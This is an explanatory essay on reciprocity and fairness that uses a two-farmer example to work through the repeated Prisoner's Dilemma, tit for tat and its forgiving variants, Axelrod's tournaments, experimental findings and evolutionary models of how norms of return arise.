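# Reciprocity, Tit for Tat and Fairness: Where Norms of Return Come From and What They Can Justify

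## Reciprocity, retaliation, fairness and impartial justice defined

Reciprocity means returning a benefit for a benefit (positive reciprocity) or a harm for a harm (negative reciprocity). Neighbours who lend each other tools practise it, and so do feuding families. Modern explanations of why people behave this way draw heavily on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Moral philosophers ask whether the way a person has treated us settles what we owe that person.

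The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the basic problem in 1740, in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Two neighbours grow corn. Anna's is ripe today and Ben's will be ripe tomorrow (the names are not Hume's), and each would gain from the other's help. Ben would have to work first. He feels no kindness for Anna and knows that she feels none for him, so he could rely only on her gratitude for help tomorrow, and he expects little of it. He therefore doesn't help her, she doesn't help him the next day, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

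Hume thought gratitude a weak guarantee that a favour will be returned, because a benefactor who helps only for gain weakens the other's sense of obligation and sets an example of selfishness. He therefore relied on self-interest instead. Ben can learn to help Anna without caring about her, because he foresees that she will return the service in order to get more services later, from him or from others. A promise, on this account, is a form of words by which a speaker accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he fails to keep it. Friends still do each other favours without seeking a return, and Hume held that people invented the words "I promise" to distinguish self-interested dealings from friendly ones.

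### Four things called reciprocity

If Ben helps for Hume's reason, reciprocity is a *strategy*. He helps because it benefits him, and he has no reason to continue once it doesn't. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The final harvest reveals who was only following a strategy. Suppose Ben has brought in Anna's corn, and Anna has already sold her farm and is leaving for a place where nobody knows her. If returning help was only ever a strategy for her, she leaves without helping Ben with his harvest.

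Many people in her position would stay the extra day. That is reciprocity as a psychological *disposition*, the only sense in which the economists Fehr and Gächter (2000) use the word in *Fairness and Retaliation*. They exclude kind or hostile responses motivated only by future gain, as well as altruism, which they define as unconditional kindness. On a real farm it's hard to rule out that Anna hopes for something later, so the evidence comes from laboratories, where strangers deal with each other once, anonymously and for real money. In the studies that Fehr and Gächter review, between 40 and 66 percent of subjects reciprocated and between 20 and 30 percent behaved quite selfishly. Researchers largely agree that the behaviour exists but disagree about its source. Some think people want equal outcomes, others think they want to reward good intentions and punish bad ones, and a few suspect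 that the subjects haven't worked out what is in their interest.

If reciprocity is a duty, a person who lacks the disposition to return favours can still be at fault for not returning one. Komter's *Idealized versus Real-Life Reciprocity* credits the sociologist Alvin Gouldner with distinguishing reciprocity as a pattern of exchange from reciprocity as a moral norm. It traces the norm back at least to Cicero, who thought no duty more indispensable than returning a kindness. The philosopher Lawrence Becker wrote the standard modern defence of reciprocity. Schmidtz's *What Is Reciprocity?* (2012) quotes his definition of it as a disposition to return good in proportion to the good received and to make reparation for harm done.

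Becker's definition covers repairing the harm *we* have done. How we should respond to harm others do to us is less settled, even in Becker's own work. A reviewer of Becker (1990) summarised the book's view as being that we should resist harm "rather than retaliate for it". Yet Becker's encyclopedia article *Reciprocity* defines reciprocating as returning good in proportion or retaliating proportionately. So a duty to repay kindness doesn't by itself imply a duty, or even a permission, to repay injury. The article also lists as open questions whether we must reciprocate for goods we never asked for and whether reciprocity is a basic moral principle. Becker reports that most philosophers think it a subsidiary one, and unproblematic only where the dealings are fully voluntary.

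In its last sense, reciprocity is a *condition* on a duty that has some other source, so I owe the duty only if you do your part. Suppose the valley needs a dam and everyone owes a day's work on it. Ben accepts that he owes his day, but only if the others do theirs, even though he isn't repaying anyone. The political philosopher Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, argues that duties to share the fruits of cooperation fairly are conditional in this way, because their point is a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals, and nobody can create such a relationship alone. He does not extend the condition to every duty. We must not torture people, and must save a drowning person when we can do so with little sacrifice, whatever that person would have done for us. He also thinks we still have duties to people who are unable, rather than unwilling, to reciprocate. Lister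 later built a book around the distinction between reciprocity as a fact of psychology, as a duty and as a limiting condition on other duties, according to New Books Network's *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity" (Oxford UP, 2024)*.

The four senses do not always coincide in practice, and arguments about reciprocity often go wrong by starting with one and ending with another. For example, the finding that half of all subjects repay strangers describes people's dispositions, but it does not by itself support the claim that I may stop doing my share when you stop doing yours.

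### Retaliation, fairness and impartial justice

Retaliation means harming someone, or withdrawing help from them, because they harmed you or failed to help you. If Ben breaks his promise to help with Anna's harvest, and she then refuses to help with his, she retaliates. She may do it to teach him to turn up next year, or merely because she is angry. Calling her refusal retaliation doesn't imply that it is right or wrong. Retribution is narrower, because it means punishing someone because they deserve it, within limits set by the wrong they did. Some retaliation seems plainly permissible. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) adopts, distinguished two ways of breaking an agreement. We break it offensively when our partner has kept it, and defensively when our partner can no longer reasonably expect us to honour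 it. Anna's refusal is defensive, but it would have been offensive if Ben had helped her.

Fairness means treating people's claims by a rule that applies to everyone alike. In experiments the rule is usually an equal or a proportional split. Impartial justice is the broader idea of what people are owed regardless of their power, their closeness to the judge or any favours they have done the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* starts from the Roman formula of a constant will "to render to each his due", and concludes from it that justice concerns claims, which people can demand, unlike charity, which they can only beg for. Justice also concerns consistency, since cases that are alike in the relevant respects call for the same treatment.

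Some cases from the farmers' valley show how these ideas separate.

The village owns one threshing barn, and the steward lends it in the order in which people sign up. Anna signs up late because her child was ill. She asks the steward, whose roof she mended in the spring, to move her up the list. He refuses, and rain spoils part of her crop. His refusal is harsh and a poor return for the roof repair, but it is fair by the rule because he would have refused anyone. It isn't retaliation, because Anna has done him no wrong. One might still object that the rule itself should make room for illness, and impartial justice is the standard for judging the rule.

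Suppose Ben spends a day helping with Anna's harvest and a day helping with Carl's, and neither helps with his. The next year he refuses to help Anna but helps Carl, who is his cousin. Anna gave him cause, and he has returned like for like. But the retaliation is unfair, because Anna and Carl failed him in the same way and he penalized only Anna, when the only difference between them was a family tie.

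A fair act may also return nothing to anyone. Suppose two newcomers Ben doesn't know ask for his one spare plough, and he tosses a coin to choose between them. Neither has done him a favour, and he expects none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of tossing a coin to decide which team bats first. The procedure is fair, but fairness doesn't require any particular result, because neither team has a claim to bat first.

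Reciprocity and impartial justice can conflict. Suppose Anna and Ben dispute a strip of land and ask a neighbour to settle it. The neighbour would have lost last year's harvest without Ben's help. That gives her good reason to lend him her cart, but impartial justice forbids her to award him the strip in return.

The Roman formula leaves unclear whether a person's due is what the rules now in force assign or what better rules would assign. Hume took the first view of property. He dismissed equality and merit as principles for allotting it, and recognised no independent standard for assessing the rules. Most later theories of justice keep such a standard, and without one the complaint about the threshing barn would be hard even to state.

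### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists study the farmers' difficulty in a simpler form, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. For Anna and Ben, cooperating means helping. Ben's payoff comes first in each cell.

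| | Anna helps | Anna refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ben helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ben refuses** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, is 5. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1. S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector, is 0. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because T > R > P > S.

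If Anna helps, Ben gets 5 by refusing and 3 by helping. If she refuses, he gets 1 by refusing and 0 by helping. Refusing is better for him whatever she does, so game theorists say it *dominates* helping. The same is true for Anna. If each chooses what is best for themselves, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both helping.

Mutual refusal is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone. If both players refuse, each gets 1, and one who switches to helping drops to 0. If both help, each gets 3, and one who switches to refusing gets 5, so mutual help is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and in this game it leaves both players worse off than mutual help would.

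The farmers are no better placed than the prisoners, even though Anna chooses after seeing what Ben did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows this by working backwards through the "farmer's dilemma". If Ben has helped, Anna gets 5 by refusing and 3 by helping. If he hasn't, she gets 1 by refusing and 0 by helping. Ben can foresee that she will refuse either way, so he refuses too, because he would get 0 by helping and 1 by refusing.

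A change in Anna's feelings alone would alter the result. Suppose she feels guilty when she cheats someone who has helped her, and the guilt lowers her payoff by more than 2. Refusing Ben after he has helped is now worth less than 3 to her, so she helps. If Ben refuses first, she feels no guilt about refusing in return. Anna's payoffs now include a reciprocal disposition, which Ben needn't share. As long as he knows she has it, helping her is his best move even if he cares only about his own crop.

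Repetition is the other way out, and the one Hume had in mind. Cheating a helper brings 5 where 3 was available, a single gain of 2. If the partner then refuses to help ever again, each later harvest brings 1 where it could have brought 3, a loss of 2 every time. With enough harvests to come, cheating is a bad bargain. (Steady help also beats taking turns at exploiting each other, which averages 2.5 a round.)

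In theory, it matters a good deal whether the players know when the game will end. If Anna and Ben know they will meet exactly ten times, the tenth round is a one-shot game and both refuse. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they refuse then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, requires a known last round, so game theorists usually avoid it by assuming a fixed probability, written *w*, that the same two players will meet again after each round. If *w* is 0.9, the players can expect ten rounds on average, but no round is ever certain to be the last. Real people are less sensitive to whether the end is known. In long games of known length, they behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds, and Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not settle into constant defection either. John Nash, after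 whom the equilibrium is named, commented on Flood and Dresher's draft that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from one round, and that nobody could be expected to reason backwards through all of them.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If Anna will refuse every year whatever Ben does, Ben's best reply is to refuse every year too, so endless mutual refusal remains an equilibrium.

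### Explaining a norm and justifying it

Explaining why people have norms of return is different from showing that those norms are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of game theory and ethics similarly separates explanatory from justificatory uses of the theory. Hume's account of promises is mainly an explanation. People first keep their word out of self-interest. Later, with help from education and politicians, "a sentiment of morals concurs with interest", and breaking a promise comes to feel wrong as well as foolish.

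An explanation of this kind can be correct even for a norm that nobody should defend. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that potentially any norm can become stable when enough members of a group are willing to punish those who break it. Revenge, for example, may deter further slights against a family where there is no strong public authority. This helps explain why honour killing persists in some places, but it does not justify the practice, which can keep a cycle of violence going for years. Ordinary exchange has a milder form of the same problem. Komter points out that even lasting exploitation involves some reciprocity, with most of the duties on one side and most of the benefits on the other.

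A norm's origins can matter to whether it is justified. If a norm survives because everyone does better with it than without it, that is some reason to keep it, and Hume himself reasoned this way. A wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee is bound to pay, while a man who promises money to a robber is not, though both act from fear. Hume thought that only public interest and convenience could explain the difference. But a justification also needs the premise that serving the public interest makes a rule right, and some reply to the people who gain least from the rule, and the game supplies neither.

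Whether it is in Anna's interest to cheat Ben is a separate question from whether it is wrong, though the two are easy to confuse. Everyone in the valley might agree that she would be a fool to cheat him while he is strong, well connected and likely to be her neighbour for thirty years. If he falls ill and loses his friends, the payoffs change, but it is much less obvious that what she owes him changes too.

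## How tit for tat sustains cooperation

Suppose Anna plays tit for tat with Ben, who knows her rule and cares only about his own crop. Helping her is in his interest only if *w*, the chance that they will meet again, is high enough, and a little algebra gives the threshold.

### When tit for tat is a best reply to itself

A payoff one round ahead is worth only *w* times its face value to Ben, because there may be no next round. A payoff two rounds ahead is worth *w*² times its face value, and so on. Getting 3 in every round is therefore worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + ... = 3/(1 − *w*).

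Ben could follow many plans, but he only needs to compare three: always helping, always refusing and alternating. Anna's move depends only on his last one, which she copies, so each year he faces one of two situations: she is about to help, or she is about to refuse. Whatever is best for him in a situation once is best whenever it recurs. If he helps when she is about to help, he will help every year. If he refuses instead, she will refuse the next year. He can then keep refusing, and neither ever helps again, or he can help her that year, which wins back her help and lets him cheat her again.

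Always helping is worth 3/(1 − *w*). If Ben always refuses, he gets 5 in the first year, because Anna starts by helping, and 1 in every year after that. This is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Helping is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

If he alternates, starting with a refusal, Anna is always one step behind him. His payoffs run 5, 0, 5, 0, which is worth 5/(1 − *w*²). Helping every year is at least as good when

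*w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Cheating Anna once gains Ben 2. To regain her cooperation, he has to help her the next year while she refuses to help him, which leaves him 3 worse off that year. So he is no better off overall for cheating if 3*w* is at least 2, which is the second condition.

| *w* | Rounds expected | Always help | Always refuse | Alternate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
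| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6.67 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.32 |

When *w* is 0.6, steady help earns one point more than steady refusal, but alternating between the two earns more than either. For steady help to do at least as well as alternating, *w* must be at least 2/3, which means the players can expect at least three meetings. Anna faces the same choices as Ben, so two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium whenever *w* is at least 2/3. This logic underlies the biologist Robert Trivers's 1971 suggestion that natural selection can favour costly help between unrelated animals.

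Tit for tat needs a higher *w* than harsher rules do, because Anna's readiness to forgive makes alternating worthwhile for Ben unless he is patient enough. If she instead answered a single refusal by never helping again, a rule game theorists call grim trigger, Ben could not win her back. Alternating would then be useless to him, and a *w* of 1/2 would be enough.

Anna's threat to retaliate is also weaker than it looks. Suppose Ben refuses once and then goes back to playing tit for tat. If Anna retaliates, the two take turns refusing each other, and she gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − *w*²). If she lets it pass and helps, he copies the help she gave him the year before, and both return to 3 a year. Letting it pass is better for her whenever *w* is above 2/3, which is exactly the condition under which her threat deters Ben from refusing. So in a long relationship the threat works only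 if Ben believes that Anna will carry it out against her own interest, from anger or habit or because she doubts that his lapse was a one-off.

### Axelrod's tournaments

The calculation assumes that the partner plays tit for tat. In real life nobody knows what rule a stranger follows, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod wanted to know which rules do well against a mixture. He invited game theorists to send in computer programs and had each one play all the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Each game lasted 200 moves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fourteen people entered. Anatol Rapoport, a professor at the University of Toronto, submitted tit for tat, the simplest program, and it won with an average of 504 points a game. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have scored 600 each.

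The eight top programs were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves. Their average scores ranged from 472 to 504, while the best of the other programs scored 401. Among the top eight, a program that used grim trigger came last. Axelrod also found that tit for two tats, a more forgiving rule that defects only after the other player defects twice in a row, would have beaten tit for tat if anyone had entered it. He had sent it to the contestants as a sample entry.

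Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported that tit for tat won again in a second tournament, whose 62 entrants had been able to study the results of the first. This time the players didn't know how long a game would last. Axelrod drew the lengths in advance as if each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so *w* was about 0.997.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to five properties. It was *nice*, meaning it was never the first to defect. It was *provocable*, because it answered a defection at once, and *forgiving*, because it resumed cooperating as soon as the other player did. It was *not envious*, because it didn't try to score more than its opponent. And it was *clear*, so other players could work out its strategy and adjust.

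The lack of envy is the most surprising of these, because it means tit for tat never beats anyone. It defects only in reply to a defection, so in any match it either ties its opponent or scores exactly 5 points less, when the opponent's last defection goes unanswered. It won the tournaments because they ranked strategies by total points across all matches, and its matches tended to go well for both sides. García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that a contest that counted pairwise victories would have ended very differently.

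Tit for tat was the most likely winner of Axelrod's second tournament, but not a certain one. Axelrod had run the full set of matches only once, and several programs made random choices, so a rerun could end differently. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the programs' original Fortran code, which no longer exists for the first tournament, and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times on modern machines. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had officially come third won about 31 percent. The original runner-up fell to twelfth, and Knight and colleagues found a bug in its code that may or may not have affected the 1980 result.

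The field suited tit for tat. The programs cooperated on about 75 percent of moves, and many entrants, knowing that tit for tat had won the first time, wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues added between one and four newer strategies to the original field, in every possible combination from a pool of 209, tit for tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of the time. When they added all 209 at once, for a total of 272, the best of Axelrod's entries was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place. Researchers had trained most of the programs above it by machine learning. These programs did well partly by exploiting weak opponents, which goes against Axelrod's advice, but they still cooperated strongly with one another.

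Borufsen's program is mostly tit for tat with some additions. It can break out of a run of mutual or alternating defections, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent looks random or hostile. These additions helped it little in 1980, but they help much more when players make mistakes.

### What one mistake does

Noise is a small chance that a player carries out or perceives a move wrongly. Say Anna and Ben have both played tit for tat for years, and one summer Anna means to help Ben but can't come because her cart breaks an axle. Ben takes this as a refusal, so he refuses the next year, while Anna helps because he helped the year before. The year after that, Anna refuses because Ben did, and Ben helps because Anna did. Without another mistake, they will alternate like this forever, even though neither ever meant to cheat and both are following tit for tat. Their average payoff in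 these years is 2.5 each instead of 3.

Axelrod saw such an echo in his first tournament, caused by an attempt to gain extra points rather than by accident. A program by Johann Joss played tit for tat but defected unprovoked about one time in ten. Against tit for tat, it first did this on move 6, and the two programs then took turns defecting. Another unprovoked defection on move 25 started a second echo on the moves in between, and from then on both programs defected every time. They finished with 241 and 236 points, while steady cooperation would have earned them 600 each.

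Suppose mistakes keep happening, with the same small chance on every move. From mutual help, a mistake by either player starts the echo. During the echo one player is due to help and the other to refuse. If the one due to refuse slips, both help and the trouble is over. If the one due to help slips, both refuse, and they keep refusing until the next mistake starts the echo again. Each of these phases lasts until the next slip by either player, so all of them last equally long on average. But every exit from mutual help or mutual refusal leads into the echo, while the echo leads out to each of the two half the time. Over a long game the pair therefore spends half its time in the echo, a quarter helping each other and a quarter refusing:

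½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who tossed a coin for every move would also average 2.25. Making mistakes rarer doesn't change the tit for tat pair's average in an endless game, but the pair takes longer to reach it. If each move goes wrong 1 percent of the time, the first mistake comes after about fifty rounds. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) sets out the general method for calculating these averages, which treats the four possible outcomes of a round as states and works out how often a pair visits each.

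Knight and colleagues replayed Axelrod's tournament with 1 percent noise, and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program came tenth. Average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and the winner cooperated slightly less than average. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is somewhat unfair to the old entries, because many entrants would have built in some protection had they known that mistakes were possible.

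### Generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift

The obvious fix is to overlook some defections. A player using *generous tit for tat* always returns help, and also helps after a randomly chosen fraction of refusals. The randomness matters because a partner who knew which refusals would go unpunished could refuse only on those occasions.

The same two temptations as before limit how generous Anna can be. Suppose she forgives a fraction *q* of refusals and the game is very long. If Ben always refuses, he gets 5 when she forgives and 1 when she doesn't, an average of 1 + 4*q*. This is no more than the 3 he would get by always helping if *q* is at most 1/2. If he alternates, he gets 5 in the years he refuses. In the years he helps, he gets 3 if she has forgiven him and 0 if she hasn't. His average is (5 + 3*q*)/2, which is at most 3 only if *q* is at most 1/3. So Anna can forgive up to a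 third of refusals. If she forgave more, Ben would do better by alternating than by always helping.

She can safely forgive less often in shorter relationships. The limit for any *w* is 1 − 2/(3*w*), or about a quarter when *w* is 0.9. At *w* = 2/3 the limit is zero, so she cannot safely be more forgiving than plain tit for tat.

At a *q* of 1/3, an echo between two generous players has a one-in-three chance of ending each round, so a mistake leads to about three bad rounds on average instead of an indefinite number. With 1 percent noise, they average about 2.97 a round, close to the full 3. But generosity also helps cheats, since someone who always refuses gets about 2.33 a round from a generous player and only 1 from a strict one. In one of their tournaments, Knight and colleagues added a set of more recent strategies to Axelrod's field, and generous tit for tat came third and plain tit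 for tat fourth.

*Contrite tit for tat* instead keeps track of who is in the wrong. The economist Robert Sugden described a rule of this kind in 1986. A contrite player retaliates only if the other's refusal was unprovoked. If she failed to help first, she accepts one refusal in return and keeps helping. After the broken axle, Ben refuses once, Anna helps him anyway, and the year after that, both help. Each has been let down once, and cheats gain no more than they would against plain tit for tat.

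But contrition works only if both players agree about what happened. Suppose Anna did come to help, but Ben didn't see her in the fog. He refuses to help the next year and thinks he is justified. She knows she did nothing wrong, so she sees his refusal as unprovoked and retaliates. He thinks his refusal made them even, so he sees her retaliation as a new wrong. The echo starts again, with each sure of being the injured party. Generosity works as well here as in the other case, because a generous player's response doesn't depend on who was at fault.

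Under *win-stay lose-shift*, a player repeats her last move if it earned her 3 or 5 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0, regardless of who was at fault. Anna's slip earns her 5, so she refuses again, while Ben gets 0 and switches to refusing. Each then gets 1, so both switch back to helping. The table shows the moves of two players who follow the same rule, starting with the round of Anna's mistake. Her move comes first, and C stands for helping and D for refusing.

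| Rule | Moves after a mistake | What a constant refuser earns per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit for tat | DC, CD, DC, CD, ... | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat (*q* = 1/3) | The same, with a 1 in 3 chance each round of returning to CC | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit for tat | DC, CD, CC, CC, ... | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DC, DD, CC, CC, ... | 3 |

The last row shows the weakness of win-stay lose-shift. Against someone who always refuses, its player keeps switching back to helping, so the refuser earns 5 and 1 in turn. That averages 3, the same as an honest partner earns, but because the 5 comes first, the refuser comes out slightly ahead for any *w* below 1. With these payoffs, win-stay lose-shift is therefore not quite a best reply to itself, although it is in versions of the game where the payoff for cheating is a little lower. Its advantage is that it keeps people who help unconditionally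 from multiplying, because a player who refuses one of them by mistake and earns 5 will keep refusing.

All of these rules look back one round, or little more. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies which nice strategies that react to the other player's last *n* moves can sustain full cooperation as an equilibrium. An opponent cannot gain by deviating from full cooperation with such a strategy, even by using a longer memory. Players can also use the history to judge what sort of partner they have. The simulated "Bayesian reciprocators" in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* update their beliefs about whether a partner is selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator like themselves. They usually identify a selfish partner within a few interactions, but take longer to tell an altruist from another reciprocator because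 both begin by cooperating.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists and biologists have had people play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money, often with a known chance after each round that the game will end. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) reviews these experiments and concludes that, overall, theory is good at predicting when people will cooperate but has difficulty predicting which strategies they will use.

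The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette analysed 15 studies and found that cooperation rises with the probability of another round and the reward for mutual cooperation (R), and falls as the temptation to defect (T) increases. In *The shadow of the future promotes cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Blake, Rand and colleagues (2015) found that 10- and 11-year-olds also cooperated substantially more in repeated games than in one-shot ones, using conditional strategies.

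People cooperate more when cooperation is a reasonable gamble as well as an equilibrium. Suppose Ben thinks a new partner is equally likely to always refuse or to play grim trigger. With the payoffs used here, starting with grim trigger is a better bet for him than always refusing only if *w* is at least 0.6. If *w* is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation between two grim trigger players would be stable once established, but opening with it is too risky.

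Finding out which strategies people use is harder, because a strategy specifies what someone would do after every possible history, and subjects experience only one. Some experimenters ask subjects to choose or write a complete plan, then play it on their behalf. Others estimate which strategy on a list most likely produced the subjects' moves. Either way, the researchers' list limits which strategies they can find. If two people cooperate throughout, their moves fit tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation equally well.

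With those cautions, the results are fairly consistent. When there is always a chance of another round, the most common strategies are tit for tat and its variants, always defecting, and grim trigger. Many people do play like Axelrod's winner, but many others use the harshest strategies available. Noise lowers cooperation even at a small error rate, and people adapt to it. Subjects in the experiments of Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012) said they tended to attribute a partner's first defection to error and to defect only after several. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber call this leniency and distinguish it from forgiveness, the willingness to resume cooperating afterwards. People arrived at both without doing the calculations above, which suggest that both are sensible.

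Win-stay lose-shift hardly appears, even though it often takes over in evolutionary simulations. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that it feels wrong to people because a pair can return to cooperation only after both defect. After breaking her axle, Anna would have to refuse Ben again, this time on purpose, before the two could cooperate. Most people would instead apologise and turn up the next time.

### Is repetition enough?

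Tit for tat can thus sustain cooperation between people who already use it, and many people use something like it. Some also claim that repeated dealings explain why people reciprocate at all, even in laboratory experiments where they repay strangers they will never meet again. On the usual account, our ancestors lived in small groups where most people met again. Cheating someone you would see tomorrow did you more harm than being decent to someone you would never see again, so natural selection favoured people who treat every encounter as the possible start of a relationship.

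Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, argue that repetition doesn't reliably produce cooperation even between people who meet again, so the explanation fails at its first step. One of them is Ernst Fehr, whose earlier work with Gächter supplied much of the evidence that people reciprocate with strangers.

Efferson and colleagues' objection starts from the fact that most real help comes in degrees. Ben can give Anna two hours of work, or seven, or ten. In their model, one player gives the other any part of an endowment, the gift doubles in value on the way, and the other then chooses how much to give back. Each simulated individual has an opening gift and a rule for answering the partner's latest gift. Some rules *escalate*, always returning a bit more than came in, up to the maximum. Others *de-escalate*, always returning a bit less. The important rules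 are those the researchers call *ambiguous reciprocity*, which return more than they receive when the partner gives little, and less when the partner gives a lot. Ben is an ambiguous reciprocator if he gives three hours after receiving none and seven after receiving ten.

Cooperation evolves and lasts if the model leaves out ambiguous rules, but if it allows them, cooperation appears and then collapses in the same sequence each time. Players who open generously and escalate take over first. Once everybody gives the maximum, nobody can escalate further, so how strongly players would escalate no longer matters and drifts at random. Some degrees of escalation can resist ambiguous reciprocators, while others that are barely different cannot. The population eventually drifts to a degree that cannot, and ambiguous reciprocators spread until de-escalators displace them. The players who remain reciprocate,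 but they open with small gifts and return even less. Efferson and colleagues raised the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000, and separately made gifts quadruple instead of double, but neither change helped much.

Competition between groups did not solve the problem alone either. It favoured cooperation only when few people moved between groups, wealth almost entirely determined which group won, and a group still held its gains from cooperation when it competed. Combining repeated interaction with competition between groups worked far better, and across a wide range of conditions. Repetition creates fragile cooperation, and competition between groups stabilises it. The individuals that evolved were generous, escalating reciprocators inside their group and ungenerous reciprocators outside it.

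Efferson and colleagues then had people from two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play a one-shot version of the game, and found the same pattern. First movers gave more to members of their own group, and second movers tended to escalate with their own group and de-escalate with the other.

The experiment fits the combined model better than either simple one, but it is a single study of two groups, and people could also learn over a lifetime whom to trust. The modelling result seems to me stronger, or at least harder to dismiss.

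The objection concerns whether reciprocal dispositions would have evolved in people who don't reason like Hume's farmer. It doesn't affect the calculation about *w*, so a farmer who does reason that way can still see that helping is in his interest.

García and Traulsen describe a similar problem in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where players can only help or refuse, not choose how much to help. In a population of tit-for-tat players, someone who helps unconditionally earns exactly as much as everyone else, so unconditional helpers can multiply by chance. Once there are enough of them, constant defectors can spread by exploiting them. Simulations that include only these three strategies overstate how much cooperation will evolve. When García and Traulsen added every other strategy that reacts to the opponent's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably.

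In these models, as in the algebra, cooperation depends on how likely the players are to meet again. In the simulations in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), populations that relied on direct reciprocity (I treat you as you treated me) became mostly cooperative when the chance of another round was 0.99, but not when it was 0.5.

Nowak's 2026 simulations are more encouraging. Individuals in his model mostly copy the strategies of those who earn more, but occasionally try a new one at random. Cooperation often failed in a population of 100. With 1,000 individuals, about one in a hundred of whom tried something new each generation, the population reached the highest possible payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma he tested, even when helping someone meant giving up almost as much as that person gained.

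In his explanation too, cooperation usually breaks down because reciprocators drift into being too lenient. In a large population whose members often try new strategies, the variety slows that drift, and if defectors do take over, a strategy like tit for tat soon appears and can push them back. The result depends on how new strategies arise. Nowak made most of them respond in nearly all-or-nothing ways, and the process worked much less well when he drew them evenly from all the possibilities.

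This answers García and Traulsen's worry better than it answers Efferson and colleagues'. Nowak's players either help or refuse, so none of them can return only part of the help they received, such as seven hours for ten. Most of his games also never end, and his populations mix freely, whereas Efferson and colleagues modelled groups of 24 with some migration between them. Ancestral human life was probably more like the small groups, though Efferson and colleagues think much about it will stay unknown.

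## How reciprocity becomes a shared norm

Under tit for tat, Anna copies only what Ben last did to her, so she has no reason to treat him differently if he refuses to help Carl, a third farmer. The strategy also has no concept of a wrong. Anna answers a refusal with a refusal whether Ben was lazy or was retaliating for something she had done. A norm, unlike a strategy, includes a standard by which people judge conduct, even conduct that didn't affect them. It also involves third parties who act on that standard, so if Ben cheats Carl, people who have never dealt with Carl will treat Ben worse.

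### Emotions and reputations

In the same 1971 work that applied the logic of repeated dealings to animals, Trivers also suggested which feelings make people reciprocate without calculating the payoffs. Gratitude makes people want to return help, and more strongly when the help was a large sacrifice for the giver. Moral anger stops them from continuing to help someone who gives nothing back. It also makes the threat behind tit for tat believable, because an angry Anna will refuse Ben even when overlooking his lapse would serve her better. Guilt leads a cheat to make amends before he loses a useful partner. Curry (2004), in *Morality as Natural History*, reports that Trivers also explained sympathy, revenge and the sense of justice as adaptations for cooperation.

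These feelings mostly connect two people who deal with each other. Trivers noticed that a return might also come from somebody else, and the biologist Richard Alexander built a theory of morality on that possibility in two books, from 1979 and 1987. Sigmund (2013) explains in *The basis of morality* that Alexander called reciprocity direct when people expect the return from the person they helped, and indirect when they expect it from anyone else. Members of a group continually assess one another, and those with a good reputation get help from people who owe them nothing. Alexander concluded that "moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity". By moral systems he meant the standards of conduct in force in a group, which he distinguished from morality itself, a concept he thought much harder to define.

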